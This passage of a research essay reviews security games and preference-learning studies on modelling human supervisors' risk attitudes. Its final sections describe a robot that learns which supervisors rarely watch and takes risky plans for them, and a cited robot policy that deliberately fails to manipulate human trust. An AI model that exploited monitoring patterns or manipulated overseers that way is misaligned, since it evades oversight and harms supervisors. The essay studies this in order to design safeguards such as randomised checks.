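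Lin and colleagues' own fitted model suggests a different explanation. On a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1, the fitted penalty for the effort of bracing was only 0.01 for each of the first five, the lowest value the researchers allowed. Even a risk-neutral person who finds bracing that easy should do it whenever the chance of a push is above 0.5%. One participant said the extra effort was not a concern, and another trusted themselves more than the robot. Prospect theory also fitted the choices about as well as a plain logistic curve, and some of its parameters changed considerably when the fitting started from different values.

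Some newer methods have not yet been tested on human data. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) had programs learn what simulated users wanted from a robot moving through a crowd. A program that assumed prospect theory chose better actions when the users followed that theory, but a simpler program did better when they cared only about average outcomes. The extra parameters therefore help only if real people resemble the users who followed prospect theory, which a simulation can't establish. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, also used simulations and found that teamwork improved when an agent adapted to a partner's unknown risk attitude.

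In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee (2025) let a person's type change during the job. The robot estimates the current type from the person's actions, which increased the amount the team sorted in a produce-sorting task. The types represent conditions such as fatigue rather than attitudes to risk, but the same structure could represent a supervisor whose trust rises and falls.

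### Security games model the other side

The largest experiments on behavioural models come from *Stackelberg security games*. In these games, a defender with too few guards to protect every target commits to a random pattern of patrols, and an attacker studies it before choosing where to attack. In the Bayesian version, the defender faces several types of attacker and knows only how likely each type is. Early programs for these games assumed an attacker always chooses the best target.

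Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, had people play the attacker in a web-based game. Prospect theory and quantal response, which allows for mistakes, both described the players' choices better than perfect rationality did. But the patrols that beat the previous leading method were the ones designed for quantal response, so allowing for mistakes was more useful than allowing for the distortions in prospect theory.

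*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, avoids modelling the attacker's behaviour. This approach led to MATCH, an algorithm that limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker does something unexpected. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes MATCH as the best algorithm up to 2013.

That year, Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California improved the quantal response model. They replaced the attacker's average payoff with a weighted sum of the probability that the guard is there, the reward and the penalty. In experiments with 547 people, patrols based on this model beat MATCH, though by a smaller margin when the attackers were security experts. A large weight on the guard's presence would look like caution, so the model can capture something like a risk attitude without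 assuming a particular theory.

These experiments model the attacker, who corresponds to the worker rather than the supervisor. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) is an exception because it also models mistakes by the defender. The main lesson for a supervisor is to allow for mistakes by whoever she is monitoring.

Suppose a human courier with the same payoffs replaces the delivery robot. The courier follows quantal response, and each unit of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing a plan by about 2.7 (an illustrative value).

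| Share of plans she checks | Courier takes the risky plan | Supervisor's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 49% | 6.2 |
| 60% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 84% | 1.6% | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.95 |

Checking 43% of plans is enough for a robot that never makes a mistake, but at that rate the courier is almost indifferent and takes the risky plan nearly half the time. The supervisor does best by checking about 84%. Checking that often makes her look very cautious, even though the calculation assumes she cares only about averages.

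*Beyond Best Response* (2026) presents quantal response as insurance in network defence. The defences it recommends differ only slightly from those designed for a perfectly rational attacker, but hold up better if the attacker is less rational than that. The improvement is modest, though, and the values it uses for attackers' rationality come from older experiments on physical security.

A real worker may also misjudge how often the supervisor checks. In *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, Pita, Yang and colleagues studied attackers who see the defender's pattern imperfectly. Workers probably see their supervisor's pattern imperfectly in most cases too, since few of the potential takers in Friehe and colleagues' experiment guessed the actual chance of detection.

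### When advice needs to know her attitude

In the second robot experiment, participants who heard a recommendation to watch for ten steps watched for close to ten on average. The recommendation took no account of their attitudes to risk and didn't need to, because watching for ten steps removed the danger for everyone. An adviser may still need to know what a supervisor finds tedious, since that affects whether she should check plans or watch the robot.

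A supervisor's risk attitude matters when some of her options expose her to a loss. For the graduate student whose machine has a 15% chance of dropping the parcel, watching is worth $100. Grading is worth $102 to her if she is risk-neutral and about $87 if she has square-root utility. Wrongly advising her to watch would lose her $2 if she is risk-neutral, while wrongly advising her to grade would lose her the equivalent of about $13 if she has square-root utility.

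An adviser that doesn't know which kind of student it has should therefore recommend watching if it thinks there is at least about a 13% chance that she is the risk-averse one. Recommending watching to everyone would waste at most $2 per student. A model of each student's attitude could save at most that amount, and only if it were accurate.

The adviser could also state the odds and let her decide. This corrects a mistaken belief about the odds and lets her apply her own attitude to risk. But in Tan and Basten's experiment, people could see the chance of failure at every stage and still acted too early or too late. Some supervisors would probably want a recommendation as well as the odds.

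It isn't obvious that the adviser should follow the supervisor's attitude to risk. If her employer ships thousands of parcels and pays for the ruined ones, the employer should care mostly about the average outcome and would want her to grade. An adviser that had learned her caution would recommend more watching than the employer wants. If she is cautious because the employer makes her pay for the parcel, changing that rule would be simpler than modelling her.

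The case for learning what a person wants is stronger. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) compared three robots. One assumed that the person shared its priorities, another learned the person's priorities but kept pursuing its own, and the third learned the person's priorities and adopted them. People trusted the third robot most. That trust may make them more willing to take its advice, but it doesn't make the advice good.

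### Can a program learn one supervisor's attitude?

Most supervisors provide little data for a program to learn from. The program may need to observe a supervisor on about 96 jobs to estimate how often she watches, within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence. Those observations would show how often she watches, but not why. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their risk-aware model could overfit with too little data.

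A program can learn more from each observation by choosing informative situations. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method for finding situations likely to reveal a part of the person's risk attitude that earlier observations haven't. For the graduate student, that could mean offering $25 an hour for grading instead of $20. The approach is limited in supervision, because nobody should make a real robot more dangerous to find out how its supervisor reacts.

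A supervisor's mistakes can also be informative. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) shows that a player's payoffs can be easier to learn if she follows quantal response than if she is perfectly rational. A perfectly rational player's choices reveal only which option she prefers. Under quantal response, she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of her mistakes also reveals how strongly she prefers one to the other. This assumes that her mistakes follow the model.

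More data won't necessarily separate a supervisor's risk attitude from her beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recovering rewards exactly requires an additional condition, such as knowing a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero. It also notes that models inevitably leave out things the person cared about.

Whether a program needs to know why a driver is cautious depends on the program's purpose. A self-driving car that has to avoid her can predict her braking without knowing the reason for it. A program that advises her does need the reason. If she overestimates how often the car ahead brakes, telling her the true rate should lead her to follow more closely. If she dislikes risk, she may reasonably keep her distance. To find out which reason applies, the program could tell her the rate and see whether her driving changes.

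A model fitted to one task may also fail on another. Singh and colleagues predicted each person's driving in the same game a minute later, which doesn't show that a cautious driver would be a cautious supervisor. There is reason to doubt it, because measures of risk preference agree only weakly with each other, and because estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's gambles predict the wrong choice in the tower example.

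The best reply is to fit the model to the job itself, starting from the habits of other people who do that job. This should work reasonably well for coding agents, whose users make dozens of decisions a day. But with that much data, a program that just counts decisions might predict just as well, at least until the job changes.

### Who should hold the model?

A robot can also use an accurate model of its supervisor to influence her. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020) built a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it. The robot and the person clear bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table, and the person can step in and take any object the robot reaches for.

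Including trust improved the model's fit only slightly, from a log-likelihood of −156.4 to −153.4. The trust model has at least three more parameters, and the standard penalty of one unit of log-likelihood per parameter cancels the gain. The robot that used the trust model still worked better with people. It moved the bottles first and left the glass until people trusted it more. In an online test with 201 people, participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass than with a robot that moved the glass first. The robot never dropped anything in this test, so stepping in was unnecessary. A fixed rule of starting with the easy objects would have worked as well.

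The researchers then calculated the best policy for a robot that had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. If the person let it take the first object without stepping in, the robot would deliberately fail with bottles to lower her trust, so that she would step in before it reached the glass. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) also found that a robot would manipulate trust under one model of how people respond to it, and proposed a way to correct this.

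These robots were trying to help the team, but the delivery robot has its own reasons to avoid being watched, so predicting its supervisors more accurately can make the outcome much worse. Suppose again that its strict supervisors are a mix of heavy and light watchers. A robot that knows only the mix takes the safe plan for everyone. If it learns each person's habit, it switches to the risky plan for the light watchers, who watch only 10% of jobs. It gains about 3 units on each of their jobs, and each of those supervisors loses about 18.

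A program that works for the supervisor could use the same information to warn her that she watches too little for a robot that knows her habits. If she then watched a third of jobs instead of a tenth, her average cost would fall from about 19 to 2.6. The program could also choose at random when she watches, so that the robot couldn't predict it.

A robot that benefits from being unobserved shouldn't have a model of how closely each supervisor watches. A robot that shares the person's goal may need one, since a robot arm that stacks cups, for example, has to decide which cup to reach for. Real robots may fall between these cases, and a designer who is unsure could give the robot only the average level of monitoring across all supervisors.

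A robot that shouldn't have the model shouldn't have the raw data either, because if it can tell when someone is watching, it can count how often that happens. Plan checks make it fairly easy to withhold this data. The supervisor's program could receive every plan, pick 43% at random for her to examine, and tell the robot only whether it may proceed. As long as the robot proposes safe plans, it gets the same answer whether or not she looked, so it learns nothing about her habits. The robot still has to know that 43% of plans are checked for the checks to deter it. The arrangement would fail if the company that made the robot also ran the supervisor's program and let the robot see the program's records.
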